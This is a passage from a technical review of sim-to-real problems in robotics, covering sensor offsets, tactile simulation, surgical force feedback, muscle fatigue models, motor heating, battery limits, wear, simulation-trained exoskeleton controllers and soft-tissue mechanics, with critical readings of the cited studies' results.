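| −4 cm | 0 | 15 |
| −2 cm | 20 | 17 |
| None | 20 | 18 |
| +2 cm | 20 | 19 |
| +4 cm | 0 | 15 |
| +6 cm | 0 | 11 |

*Successes in 20 trials on the real robot, from Yan and colleagues.*

The replay was perfect near the original location because the operator had steered by eye, so the recorded readings brought the tip to the right place even though they were wrong. A few centimetres away, the joints were at different angles and had different errors. The drop from 20 successes to none suggests a repeatable error, since random noise would have caused occasional failures everywhere.

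Yan and colleagues' teacher policy received the true joint positions and followed paths in simulation to within about 0.6 mm. Their student policy received joint readings with a random offset of up to 0.05 radians in each joint, fixed for the whole run. An offset of 0.05 radians in one joint moves a tip 10 cm away by about 5 mm. The student also received the image positions of five points on the instrument, from a camera that the researchers moved by up to 2 cm and rotated by up to 10° between runs. With these image positions, its average error in simulation was about 1.2 mm.

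On the real arm, the student still worked where the replay failed completely. Near the original location it did slightly worse than the replay, succeeding in 54 of 60 trials while the replay succeeded in all 60. A version trained and tested without the image points, and so without vision, failed all ten of its trials.

The walking policy and the arm policy learned in much the same way, so the training method doesn't explain why only the walking policy can do without vision. Uneven ground pushes back on the legs and changes the joint readings. When an arm moves freely, a constant offset in its joint readings has almost no other effect on them, so a longer history would not reveal it. The arm needs a second sense that measures where its tip is.

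The vision system is fragile. An operator has to mark the five points by hand at the start, and when the researchers hid two of them, successes fell from 9 to 3 in 10 trials. When they turned the camera by 10°, successes fell from 19 to 8 in 20 trials. The simulated errors were also simpler than the real ones, which vary with the arm's posture and previous movements. Yan and colleagues tested only one task. They compared their policy with the replay and a general imitation-learning policy, but not with careful calibration or a conventional vision-based controller, either of which might have done as well.

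### Simulating touch

Many robot fingertips sense touch with a soft gel pad and a small camera behind it. When an object presses into the pad, the camera records the dent and the movement of dots printed on the gel. A full simulation would have to compute how the gel deforms, which is slow, so most training systems approximate the camera image instead.

*Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses one such method. The physics engine treats the pad as rigid and lets the object sink slightly into it. A program called Taxim takes the depth of this overlap at each point, blurs it to approximate the shape of the gel, and works out which way each part of the surface faces. It then assigns colours using a calibration from real sensor images. A second program, FOTS, shifts the dots according to how the object presses, slides and twists. The contact force comes directly from the physics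 engine. Because the image, the dots and the force are calculated separately, they may not agree exactly, which Wu and colleagues accepted for the sake of speed. The touch sensor that MuJoCo added in August 2025 is simpler and reports the depth of overlap and the sliding speed at chosen points.

Wu and colleagues tested whether such a simulator can predict results on a real robot. Their policies put a drink carton, a can and a cookie into a basket, following instructions to grip "firmly" or "gently". The researchers adapted each policy to the tasks using only simulated data. They then ran eight variants in simulation and on the real arm, with 20 real trials for each object and grip. The simulated and real success rates had a near-perfect linear correlation (Pearson's r = 0.998).

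Two of the eight variants never succeeded in either setting, which is an easy result for a simulator to reproduce. Without them, r was 0.961. Also excluding the next weakest policy, which succeeded in 69% of simulated trials and 68% of real ones, lowers r to 0.89, calculated from the published success rates. The simulator ranked two of the better policies in the wrong order, but their real success rates were only four percentage points apart, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues had also adjusted the size and starting position of the simulated objects until replays of real demonstrations matched, so the agreement applies to tasks for which the simulator has already been tuned.

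Forces matched much less closely between simulation and the real robot than success rates did. Told to grip the cookie firmly, one policy squeezed with 24.5 N in simulation and 6.9 N on the real robot. Its gentle grip on the real robot was 6.3 N, so the instruction made almost no difference there, whereas in simulation the firm grip was more than three times as strong as the gentle one. The policy still succeeded in 90% of the real firm-grip trials, because the cookie reaches the basket with either grip. A success rate like this would be a poor guide to performance on tasks where too much force does damage. Wu and colleagues attribute differences between the requested and measured forces to the gripper controller's settings, and the real sensor's force estimates also contain errors.

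Touch images also contributed less than force targets did. In a separate test in simulation, policies that received touch data but had no force targets to learn from succeeded in only 1% of gentle grasps. A policy with force targets but no direct touch data succeeded in a little under half, and the best policy with both succeeded in 52%. Even the policy without direct touch data relied indirectly on measured fingertip forces, because a low-level controller used them to adjust the grip.

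### Force feedback for surgeons

Surgeons who operate through a robot lose much of their sense of touch. *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces* (Miller, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reported that the hand controls of most surgical robots had no force feedback, so surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. The da Vinci 5, launched in 2024, measures pushing and pulling forces at the instrument's tip and passes them on to the surgeon's hands. *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* explains that the instruments still don't transmit grip force or the feel of a surface.

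Surgeons apply less force when the feedback is on. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons in the United States. The median force was 1.79 N with feedback off, 1.67 N on the low setting, 1.45 N on medium and 1.32 N on high, a drop of about a quarter from off to high. The share of time spent above 6.5 N also fell. The settings were not assigned at random, so surgeons who chose a high setting may have been gentler anyway or had easier operations.

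*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, a pilot study of rectal surgery, found a much larger effect on the strongest pulls. With one type of forceps, the median peak force was 36.2 N without feedback and 10.1 N with it. The comparison included few operations without feedback, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The suturing study provides better evidence on cause because it randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little experience of robotic surgery to work with or without force feedback. It reports better suturing with feedback, but in practice exercises rather than operations on patients. Lower force is also only an indirect sign of less injury, because the force that tissue can bear depends on its mechanical properties.

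## Fatigue in muscles and wear in machines

The errors in contact, motors and sensors described so far are present from a robot's first step, but others develop as muscles tire, motors heat up, batteries run down and gears wear. Most simulators leave these changes out, and training would hide them anyway because an episode often lasts only seconds and the next one starts with a fresh body. Running many simulated robots at once doesn't help. The 47 days of walking in Singh's training run came from 4,096 robots, so each walked for only about 17 minutes.

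### A model of muscle fatigue

A muscle contains many motor units, each consisting of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls. *A theoretical approach for modeling peripheral muscle fatigue and recovery* (Xia and Frey Law, 2008) models the percentage of motor units in each of three groups: active ($M_A$), fatigued ($M_F$) and resting ($M_R$).

$$\frac{dM_A}{dt} = C(t) - F M_A,\qquad \frac{dM_F}{dt} = F M_A - R M_F,\qquad \frac{dM_R}{dt} = R M_F - C(t)$$

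Active units tire at rate $F$, and fatigued units recover at rate $R$. Resting units become active at rate $C(t)$, which the model adjusts so that the active units produce the required force as long as enough resting units remain.

Suppose a person holds a constant load $L$, given as a percentage of maximum strength. Activation is much faster than fatigue, so $M_A = L$ almost from the start. The second equation then becomes $dM_F/dt = FL - RM_F$. For a muscle that starts fully rested, the solution is

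$$M_F(t) = \frac{FL}{R}\left(1 - e^{-Rt}\right)$$

The person has to let go when no resting units are left, which happens when the fatigued share reaches $100 - L$. Solving for the time gives

$$t_{\text{end}} = -\frac{1}{R}\,\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{R\,(100-L)}{F L}\right)$$

*Mathematical Models of Localized Muscle Fatigue* (Rashedi and Nussbaum, 2015) gives $F = 0.0108$ and $R = 0.0008$ per second for hand and grip muscles. At half of maximum strength, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.074 and the endurance time is 96 seconds. The last column of the table shows the effect of a small error in $F$.

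| Load (% of maximum) | Endurance | Endurance if $F$ is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 23 s | 26 s (+11%) |
| 50 | 96 s | 107 s (+12%) |
| 20 | 7.3 min | 8.3 min (+14%) |
| 10 | 23 min | 28 min (+23%) |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

*Calculated from the formula with Rashedi and Nussbaum's parameters.*

Below a load of $100/(1 + F/R)$, or about 7% of maximum strength for these parameters, recovery keeps pace with fatigue and the model muscle never gives out. The measured threshold is between 2% and 20%, according to *Exhaustion of Skeletal Muscle Fibers Within Seconds*. Near the threshold, a small change in either parameter greatly changes the predicted time. Rashedi and Nussbaum found the same sensitivity across 36 patterns of work and rest, and noted that people most need the predictions for low to moderate effort.

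### Predicted and measured endurance

The model predicts endurance well when people hold a steady load without a break. Rashedi and Nussbaum's version had a typical error of 14 seconds across 19 levels of effort, although they had tuned its two parameters to the same endurance curve they tested it against. Frey-Law, Looft and Heitsman fitted the model to several joints separately in *A three-compartment muscle fatigue model accurately predicts joint-specific maximum endurance times* (2012). For each joint, at least seven of nine predicted times fell within the range expected from earlier experiments. Most of the misses were at loads above about 80% of maximum.

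Errors are much larger when the work includes rest breaks. Rashedi and Nussbaum used four experiments in which people alternated effort and rest, with average endurance times between 62 and 720 seconds. Even after they refitted the parameters to these four results, the typical error was 206 seconds. The refit raised $F$ by half and $R$ about eightfold. One likely reason is that blood flows back into a muscle when it relaxes, which speeds recovery. $R$ therefore depends on the pattern of work as well as on the muscle, and a value measured in one task can be badly wrong in another.

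Later versions multiply $R$ during rest, often by ten or more. They still have only one fatigued state, and an experiment in *Four-compartment muscle fatigue model to predict metabolic inhibition and long-lasting nonmetabolic components* (Michaud, Beron and colleagues, 2024) shows why one isn't enough. Seven people pulled on a fixed rope as hard as they could with a bent elbow. In the first session they pulled for 45 seconds, and their force fell by about 60%. In the second they made sixty 5-second pulls with short rests, and their force fell by 51%. After the first session they were back to 99.7% of their starting strength within 10 minutes. After the second they were at 68% after 10 minutes, 82% after an hour and 93% the next day.

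Two equally weak muscles can thus need very different amounts of rest. Michaud and colleagues split the fatigued group into a short-term and a long-term part, each with its own rates. Their model's average error over both sessions was 5.1%, compared with 13.9% or 18.4% for the older model, depending on which session supplied its parameters. This comparison gives the new model an advantage because it used data from both sessions. When each version of the older model was tested only on the session that supplied its parameters, its error was 1.7% for the short session and 8.0% for the long one, compared with 4.3% and 6.0% for the new model.

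### Central and peripheral fatigue

Physiologists also distinguish central fatigue, in which the brain and spinal cord drive the muscle less strongly, from peripheral fatigue, which arises in the muscle itself or where the nerve meets it. In *A four-compartment controller model of muscle fatigue for static and dynamic tasks*, Yang, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave each kind its own compartment and made the balance between them depend on how fast the joint moves. In their experiments, people lost more strength when moving faster in seven of eight muscle groups, an effect the older model can't reproduce.

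Yang and colleagues fitted their model to 14 people and tested it on four others. Its predictions for the shoulder correlated much more strongly with the measurements than an older model's did, but the researchers caution that a high correlation doesn't mean an individual's predicted strength is accurate.

The two four-compartment models attribute the slow part of fatigue to different causes. Michaud and colleagues attribute it to central fatigue and possible small injuries in the muscle. Yang and colleagues treat central fatigue as the part that recovers quickly, and their peripheral compartment takes many hours to empty. Neither team measured the nerve signals that could have settled the question, and Yang and colleagues' test lasted less than 12 minutes, too short to accurately estimate a recovery that takes hours. Both models can still be useful for predicting force, but their compartment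 labels are weak evidence about physiology.

### Training with fatigue

Functional electrical stimulation moves a paralysed limb by sending small currents into its muscles. Stimulated muscles tire, so the same current produces less and less force. A conventional controller raises the current only after the limb has fallen behind its target. Wannawas, Shafti and Faisal (2022), in *Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning to Actuate Human Limbs through FES*, trained a policy in a simulator whose muscles weakened with use. A recurrent neural network supplied a running summary of earlier readings, so the policy could infer fatigue from the muscle's weakening response to the current, without a measurement of fatigue itself.

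The researchers then tested the policy on the biceps of healthy volunteers, after five more 90-second training episodes on the real arm. Both the policy and a conventional controller did worse than in simulation. The policy moved the arm more steadily than the conventional controller, but its average error was no lower, and in one of the two tasks it was slightly higher. Healthy volunteers are also an easier test than the technology's intended users, whose muscles may respond differently.

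The other work on training with fatigue involves animated characters. In *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation* (2023), Cheema, Xu and colleagues calculated $M_F$ for every joint of a simulated body and lowered the joint's maximum torque by the same percentage. Without any recordings of tired people, the characters learned to kick lower, bend their arms in cartwheels and pause to recover between flips. *MuscleVAE* (Feng, Xu and Liu, 2023) applies the version of the fatigue model with faster recovery during rest to muscle-driven characters, and *Fatigue-PINN* (2025) uses a neural network version to generate tired movement.

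In *Tired Actor* (August 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues extended the method to more than 11,000 recorded movements. They started each training episode at a random level of fatigue. Most movements need less than 10% of the character's maximum torque, so even a character with 90% of its motor units fatigued moves almost normally. The researchers therefore started far more episodes near exhaustion than they would have with evenly spread fatigue levels.

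On 140 movements not seen in training, the policy succeeded in 97.9% when the character started fresh, 94.3% when it started 90% fatigued and 89.3% when it started 95% fatigued. A policy trained without fatigue succeeded in 96.4% when the character started fresh, which is two fewer movements. Uneven fatigue was harder to handle than general fatigue. A character with 99% fatigue throughout its body kept its balance, but one with 99% fatigue only in its legs fell.

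Zhang and colleagues' characters took shorter steps and smaller swings but rarely paused to rest, because the task required them to match a recorded movement frame by frame. Cheema and colleagues' characters had more freedom and did rest. A fatigue model limits what a body can do, and the reward determines how the policy responds to that limit. None of these characters has a physical counterpart, so their success rates don't show how tired people move. That matters for exoskeleton controllers, which engineers often train on simulated wearers.

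### Motor heat

An electric motor heats up in much the same way as the model muscle tires. If $P$ is the heat it produces, $T_a$ the temperature of the air, $c$ the motor's heat capacity and $g$ the rate at which it loses heat, then

$$c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - g\,(T - T_a)$$

Heat builds up in a motor under load, as fatigue does in a muscle, and dissipates faster as the motor gets hotter. Most of the heat comes from electrical resistance and grows with the square of the torque. A joint that exerts twice as much torque as the others therefore produces about four times as much heat, and the whole robot has to stop when its hottest motor reaches its temperature limit.

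*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) measured motor heating on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose motors shut down at about 86 °C. It reports that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run. By the simple equation above, a motor would therefore need about 13 minutes to get roughly two-thirds of the way to its final temperature.

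Reinforcement learning handles such delays badly. With 50 commands a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty ten seconds away has less than 1% of its full weight. Adding temperature to the simulator is therefore not enough to teach a policy to avoid overheating. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) added both temperature and a penalty for hot motors. The resulting policy walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. A follow-up, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), recovered most of the lost performance in simulation.

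Ségas and colleagues penalized the temperature that each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking the same way. They calculated it at every step of training from the torques and joint speeds, averaged over about the last second. This number changes as soon as the gait does, so the policy can learn from it within a few steps. The real robot doesn't need to measure its temperature. The calculation uses a heat model with 22 parameters, which the team fitted to two runs of a single robot, each over four hours long. In later tests, which included a second robot, the model's temperature predictions were off by less than 1 °C on average.

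Carrying a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km when it used a policy trained without the penalty. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 km until the battery was empty, in a room that was 4 °C warmer. The new policy had learned to keep the legs straighter, which reduces the load on the lowest joints.

The method suits steady walking best, because it predicts the temperature the robot would reach if it kept moving the same way. A robot that sprints briefly and then rests never reaches that temperature, so the penalty would probably slow its sprints unnecessarily.

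### Battery voltage

The battery's voltage falls as it drains and also drops briefly whenever the motors draw a large current, which lowers their top speed and torque. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) models a small walking robot with 14 joints. In the model, full load lowers the voltage from 7.4 to 6.0 V and reduces peak torque by 19%.

On a larger robot, the drop in battery voltage can cut the power. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) trained a humanoid to jump up to a bar, swing from bar to bar and drop to the ground. The jump took more than 2 kW of mechanical power, and the battery voltage fell from a nominal 51 V to 34.7 V. A policy trained without a battery model drew so much current that the robot lost power. The researchers then made the simulated voltage fall in proportion to the total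 torque and penalized large voltage drops, and the real robot didn't lose power again in any trial.

The same team also modelled heat in the shoulders and elbows, which carry the robot's weight as it hangs. Their equation has the same form as the one for muscle fatigue, and any joint that holds more than 20% of its maximum torque for long enough reaches the heat limit. The heat builds up over seconds, so the build-up fits within a training episode, unlike in Ségas and colleagues' walking robot.

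Sometimes the simulator omits part of the robot's software. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, adds up the power needed by all its motors and reduces their torque if the total is too high. According to *ZEST* (2026), including this limit in the simulator helped a policy for continuous backflips transfer to the real robot.

### Parts that wear out

Motors cool down and batteries recharge, but worn parts do not recover. In the muscle model, this corresponds to setting $R$ to zero, so $M_F$ grows linearly as $FLt$ until the part fails.

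The play between gear teeth grows as they wear down, so a policy that works with a new gearbox may make the robot shake with an old one. Metal parts can also crack after many repeated loads, even if each load is far too small to break them. Engineers commonly estimate this kind of damage with Miner's rule:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is how many times the part has carried a load of size $i$, and $N_i$ is how many times it could carry that load before failing. The part is likely to fail when $D$ reaches about 1. Large loads cause most of the damage. For welded steel, design codes typically assume that a weld's life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress, so a gait that stresses a weld 20% more shortens its life by about 42%. A rigid-body simulator already computes the forces at the joints, so an engineer could use them to estimate $D$ and penalize it in the reward.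 Standard rewards for walking contain only rough substitutes, such as penalties on torque or jerky movement.

It is hard to establish how often such failures stop real robots, because few public figures exist on breakdowns and downtime in robot fleets. Ségas and colleagues measured times to shutdown in controlled tests on individual robots. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, describes eight years of experience at Burro, a company that makes farm robots, and stresses sensor interference and changing conditions in greenhouses. This is a company's account of its own product, and the problems it stresses come more from the robots' surroundings than from wear.

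More data may come from RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face. O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, reports that the project plans to offer 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 robots and to publish every attempt, including the failures. These records would show how policies fail, but they would be less useful for studying wear because each robot would run for only about 100 hours on average. Estimating reliability also requires each robot's age, its total hours of use and the length of every repair.

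### Preparing a policy for a worn body

The easiest remedy is to start training episodes with bodies in different states of wear. Training for the small walking robot varied the battery voltage between 6.5 and 8.2 V, and training for the humanoid varied joint friction from 0.1 to 2 times its normal value. If the policy also receives a history of its sensor readings, it can roughly infer its body's condition, as the muscle stimulation policy did. Zhang and colleagues' experience with fatigue levels suggests that the range must include states bad enough to affect the task.

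Longer episodes are a more obvious remedy but work less well. A three-hour walk takes 540,000 commands, and the discount factor would still give most of the consequences little weight in training. Covering 13 minutes would require a discount factor of about 0.99998, and small simulator errors would then compound over a much longer period. Where engineers can predict the final state, as with motor heat, penalizing the predicted state avoids both problems.

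Recalibration keeps the simulator matched to the body as the body ages, but it takes time. Michaud and colleagues needed two sessions at least a week apart to fit their model to one joint of one person. Some policies can instead adjust while they run, if the change affects the robot's sensor readings. Weak muscles and loose gears affect these readings, but a growing crack may not until the part breaks, so operators still have to inspect parts that could crack or replace them on a schedule.

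## Simulated people and the exoskeletons trained on them

An exoskeleton is a wearable frame whose motors add torque at the wearer's joints. Engineers have often tuned its controller by changing the assistance while a person walks and measuring how much energy the person uses. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* that tuning can take more than 30 minutes per person for walking alone. Training the controller in simulation could replace those sessions, but the simulator would then have to model the wearer as well as the exoskeleton.

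### From excitation to movement

A musculoskeletal simulation treats the skeleton as rigid segments and each muscle as a cable between bones that can only pull. At every time step, a policy that stands in for the nervous system outputs an excitation between 0 and 1 for each muscle. The muscle's activation $a$ follows after a short delay, and a Hill-type model, the usual choice in this field, converts it into a force:

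$$F = F_{\max}\left[a\, f_L(L)\, f_V(\dot L) + f_P(L)\right]$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the muscle's maximum force and $L$ is its length. The factor $f_L$ makes the muscle strongest near a middle length, and $f_V$ makes it weaker the faster it shortens. The last term, $f_P$, is the passive tension that a stretched muscle produces without activation. The equation has no term for fatigue.

The force produces a torque equal to the force times its moment arm, the distance between the muscle's line of pull and the joint's axis. A muscle that pulls with 1,000 N at a distance of 5 cm produces 50 Nm. The program adds the torques from all the muscles and the exoskeleton, then solves the same equation of motion as for a robot.

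### Training the wearer and the device together

Luo and colleagues used a model with 208 muscles and trained three neural networks at once. One network chooses joint angles that copy a recorded movement, and another finds muscle activations that produce the necessary joint torques. The third controls a hip exoskeleton. It receives only recent thigh angles and rotation speeds, which motion sensors on a real wearer's thighs can also measure. Its reward increases when the simulated muscles do less work, provided the simulated person keeps their balance and follows the recording.

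The recordings came from one person and covered ten seconds each of walking, running and stair climbing. To prepare the controller for other bodies, the researchers varied muscle strength and the exoskeleton's mass, friction and sensor delay between training episodes. They also modelled the straps as springs and dampers, because a real exoskeleton shifts against the body and loses some of its torque. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

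Training two policies together can be unstable, because every change in the wearer's gait alters the task for the exoskeleton, and vice versa. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, August 2026) divided the training into four stages. The simulated person first learned to walk, then to walk with the weight of the unpowered device. In the third stage, the exoskeleton learned when to push, with its torque limited to 6 Nm, while the person's policy stayed fixed. In the last stage, both policies learned together, with the torque limit raised to 25 Nm.

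Leaving out either of the last two stages produced a poor controller. Without the joint stage, the exoskeleton pushed at its limit for most of each stride and reversed abruptly. Without the preceding stage, the controller learned to do almost nothing, because the reward penalized large torques and the controller had not yet learned that well-timed ones help.

### Energy savings on real wearers

Researchers estimate a person's energy use from the oxygen they consume and the carbon dioxide they exhale, and subtract the rate for standing still. Luo and colleagues measured it in eight people for each activity, over the last two minutes of five-minute trials. The exoskeleton's controller had not been tuned to any of these people. Compared with wearing no device, the exoskeleton reduced energy use by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in stair climbing. Individual reductions in walking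 ranged from 19.9% to 30.8%.

Two teams published similar tests in 2026. Yuan and colleagues tested eight people, and Choi, Park and colleagues tested three in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*.

| Controller | People | Saving against device switched off | Saving against no device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 8 | about 28% | 24.3% |
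| Yuan and colleagues | 8 | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 | 6.9% | not measured |

*Average energy savings in level walking at 1.2 to 1.25 m/s. The 28% is calculated from the 24.3% saving and the 5.4% cost of wearing the device switched off.*

The choice of baseline matters because an exoskeleton has to make up for its own weight before it helps. Yuan and colleagues' device weighs 5.9 kg and raised energy use by 13.1% when it was off, while Luo and colleagues' weighs 3.2 kg. Differences between the rows therefore reflect the hardware as well as the controllers.

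All eight of Yuan and colleagues' participants used less energy with assistance than without the device. Choi and colleagues' three participants all improved too, but their savings varied so much that a 95% confidence interval runs from about −9% to 23%. Choi's team did no statistical test and presented the experiment as a demonstration of transfer. They had to multiply the simulated torque by 1.5 to make up for losses between the motor and the hip that their simulator left out.

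### Comparing simulated and real torque

A metabolic test doesn't show whether the exoskeleton behaved as it had in simulation. In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (March 2026), Park, Song and Kang criticized Luo and colleagues for not comparing its behavior in simulation and reality. They made that comparison for their own controller, which they trained at walking speeds from 0.7 to 1.5 m/s and on slopes of up to 5°, uphill and downhill. Their simulated wearer didn't copy recorded strides, but it activated its leg muscles in groups that the researchers had derived from human walking.

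The training followed the teacher-student method used for walking robots. The student received only the thigh's rotation speed about one axis, which the researchers chose because its simulated and real signals agreed best, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was negative for the other two axes.

Five healthy people then walked with the device for 30 seconds at each speed. The torque curves from simulation and reality had an average correlation of 0.82, with 0.98 uphill, 0.83 on level ground and 0.66 downhill. They typically differed by 0.03 Nm per kilogram of body mass, or about 2 Nm for a 70 kg person, compared with the simulated device's maximum of 12 Nm. So the exoskeleton pushed real people much as it had pushed the simulated one, though the match was weakest downhill. Park and colleagues didn't measure the participants' energy use or muscle activity, so these results don't show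 whether the pushes helped.

In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (September 2026) used simulation only for the timing of the assistance, which adapts to changes in walking speed. Each wearer then sets the strength of the assistance by trying two settings at a time and choosing the better one. At 75 seconds each, 30 comparisons take about 38 minutes, so the system saves little time over tuning on people. However, the wearer's choice then applies across speeds.

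In six able-bodied participants, the average helpful power rose from 5.6 W with the simulated settings to 8.4 W with the preferred ones. Much of the increase probably came from stronger pushing, because the average peak torque also rose, from 5.1 to 8.3 Nm. Li and colleagues also measured activity in two thigh muscles, and in several participants the hamstring's activity changed differently than in the simulation. The researchers concluded that more mechanical help does not necessarily mean less muscle activity.

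### Right movements, wrong muscles

Ahmad, Borden and Tucker tested this weakness directly in *Beyond Kinematics* (September 2026), asking whether simulated people who copy a human's movements also use their muscles as that human did. Their data came from one person walking for 140 seconds, with electrodes on the skin recording the electrical activity of eight leg muscles. They trained one simulated person with a version of Choi and colleagues' method in Hyfydy, an engine that models muscles and tendons in detail. They trained another with MuscleMimic, which runs in MuJoCo, where the tendons cannot stretch.

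| Agreement with the real person | Hyfydy | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles, correlation | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Joint angles, typical error | 11.9° | 14.7° |
| Muscle activity, correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Muscle activity, typical error (scale 0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.34 |

*Results for the two-dimensional models. One passage of the paper gives 0.16 and 0.31 for the MuJoCo muscle figures.*

Both simulations reproduced movement much better than muscle activity. In Hyfydy, agreement was good for one calf muscle (0.81) but negative for a hamstring muscle (−0.27). The MuJoCo model learned to walk with three muscles switched off, including the largest buttock muscle and one of the main muscles that straighten the knee. The third, the gluteus medius, mainly keeps the pelvis level from side to side, so it matters little in a two-dimensional model, which cannot tip sideways.

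A simulation can reproduce a person's movement with the wrong muscle forces because a joint's motion depends only on the net torque. Suppose a knee needs 50 Nm to straighten, and the muscles on each side have moment arms of 5 cm. The front muscle can pull with 1,000 N while the back one rests, or with 1,500 N while the back one pulls with 500 N. The knee moves the same way in both cases, but the second needs twice as much total muscle force and presses the joint surfaces together much harder.

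A whole body has far more of this freedom. Choi and colleagues' model has 90 muscles and 21 directions of movement, so a recorded movement gives at most 21 equations for 90 unknown forces, and many combinations of forces satisfy them. The training algorithm usually picks one by penalizing effort. But real people also tense opposing muscles to steady a joint, and nobody knows exactly what the nervous system minimizes.

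More realism did not always help. The muscle correlation in Hyfydy fell from 0.40 to 0.26 when Ahmad and colleagues used a three-dimensional body, and to 0.20 when they scaled the skeleton to the person's measurements. They suspect the scaling moved the muscles slightly out of place. When they added effort penalties to the MuJoCo reward, the model still could not take a step after 24 hours of training, perhaps because the penalties were too large.

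One person is a small sample, and electrical activity is only an indirect measure of force. The result may not fully apply to Choi and colleagues' finished controller, whose simulated person followed joint angles to within about 3° to 4° and had an extra reward for matching joint torques. But Choi and colleagues did not compare the simulated muscles with recordings.

Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *UniExo*, did make such a comparison for a single controller that handles walking, turning, running and walking backwards. Several simulated muscles peaked close to the right time, but one at the front of the thigh peaked as the leg swung forward, whereas in real people it peaks as the foot takes the body's weight. The reward counts effort only in the muscles that swing the hip, so the exoskeleton might relieve those muscles while adding work for others. The team tested the device on six people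 but did not measure their energy use.

A hip exoskeleton can save energy despite such errors. Its controller reads thigh movements, which the simulators reproduce fairly well, and it pushes the thigh in the direction it is already moving. Yuan and colleagues' reward in the four-stage method favours pushing this way, whichever muscles the simulated person uses. Energy savings in real wearers are therefore good evidence that the pushes are well timed, but weak evidence that the muscle model is accurate.

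Muscle errors should matter more when the aim is to protect a damaged joint or relieve a particular muscle. They also make it hard to predict how much a device will help. Choi and colleagues' simulated ankle exoskeleton raised energy use in walking by 0.7%, although its torque curve resembled one that had reduced people's energy use in experiments with a different device.

### Adaptation and patients

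People change how they walk when a machine pushes them. In Yuan and colleagues' metabolic test, the hip's range of motion grew from 44° without the device to 62° with assistance, while step rate and stride length stayed the same. The researchers measured only the hip, so they can't tell how the knee and ankle adjusted.

The simulated wearer had much more practice than the real ones. Its last training stage took about 66 million steps, or roughly 15 days of walking at 50 commands a second. The participants had ten minutes of assisted walking to get used to the device, then trials of about six minutes. With longer practice they might save more energy, as people using ankle exoskeletons did in a 2021 study by Poggensee and Collins. Longer use could also bring fatigue, sore skin or slipping straps, which such short trials would mostly miss.

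Simulated wearers also get more information than real ones. In *UniExo*, the simulated person receives exact joint and muscle readings, without the errors and delays of human proprioception, along with the next second of the movement it has to copy. A real wearer who is pushed unexpectedly has to work out what happened first, and so responds late.

The metabolic tests covered healthy people on treadmills and a stair machine. Yuan and colleagues also tried their controller outdoors on ramps and stairs, where it kept pushing in the right direction, but they had only one participant and did not measure energy use.

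Patients are a harder case because their gait can differ from the recordings used in training. Luo and colleagues write that their controller is not directly applicable to people with gait impairments. The controller stops assisting when the hip's range of motion differs from the recorded range by more than 50%.

Choi and colleagues simulated muscle weakness by cutting the maximum excitation of either the calf muscles or the hip flexors in one leg to 5% of normal. They then trained a simulated exoskeleton to help the weakened model copy a healthy gait. The trained exoskeleton pushed mainly on the weak side. At 1.2 m/s, it reduced the model's energy use by 3.7% for calf weakness and 11.7% for hip weakness, and made the two legs move more alike.

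Real impairment usually involves more than weakness. After a stroke, a person may also have stiff muscles, poor coordination and reduced sensation, and may have learned a gait that compensates for these problems. Pushing that person towards a healthy gait could help, or could disturb the movements they rely on for balance. Choi and colleagues tested no patients and say experiments with them are still necessary.

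## Soft tissue and surgical robots

A surgical robot works on organs that change shape whenever an instrument touches them, so its simulator has to compute an organ's shape as well as its position. This requires knowing how the tissue resists stretching and squeezing, which differs from patient to patient.

### How tissue responds to force

Engineers describe the stiffness of a simple elastic material with Young's modulus, which is the force per unit area divided by the fraction by which the material stretches. For steel this number is nearly constant. Soft tissue gets stiffer the more it deforms, and an exponential curve often fits it well:

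$$\sigma = A\left(e^{B\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the force per unit area, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which the tissue deforms, and $A$ and $B$ are constants for that tissue. The slope of the curve is the stiffness. If $B = 10$, tissue compressed by 20% is about 7.4 times as stiff as tissue at rest, so a stiffness measured with a gentle touch would be far too low for a firm grip.

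Tissue is also viscous. If an instrument squeezes a liver and then holds still, the force falls to a lower, steady level. *Liver Bioreactor Design Issues of Fluid Flow and Zonation, Fibrosis, and Mechanics* adds that the liver's response depends on how fast it is loaded and on earlier loads, so a second squeeze in the same place may meet different resistance.

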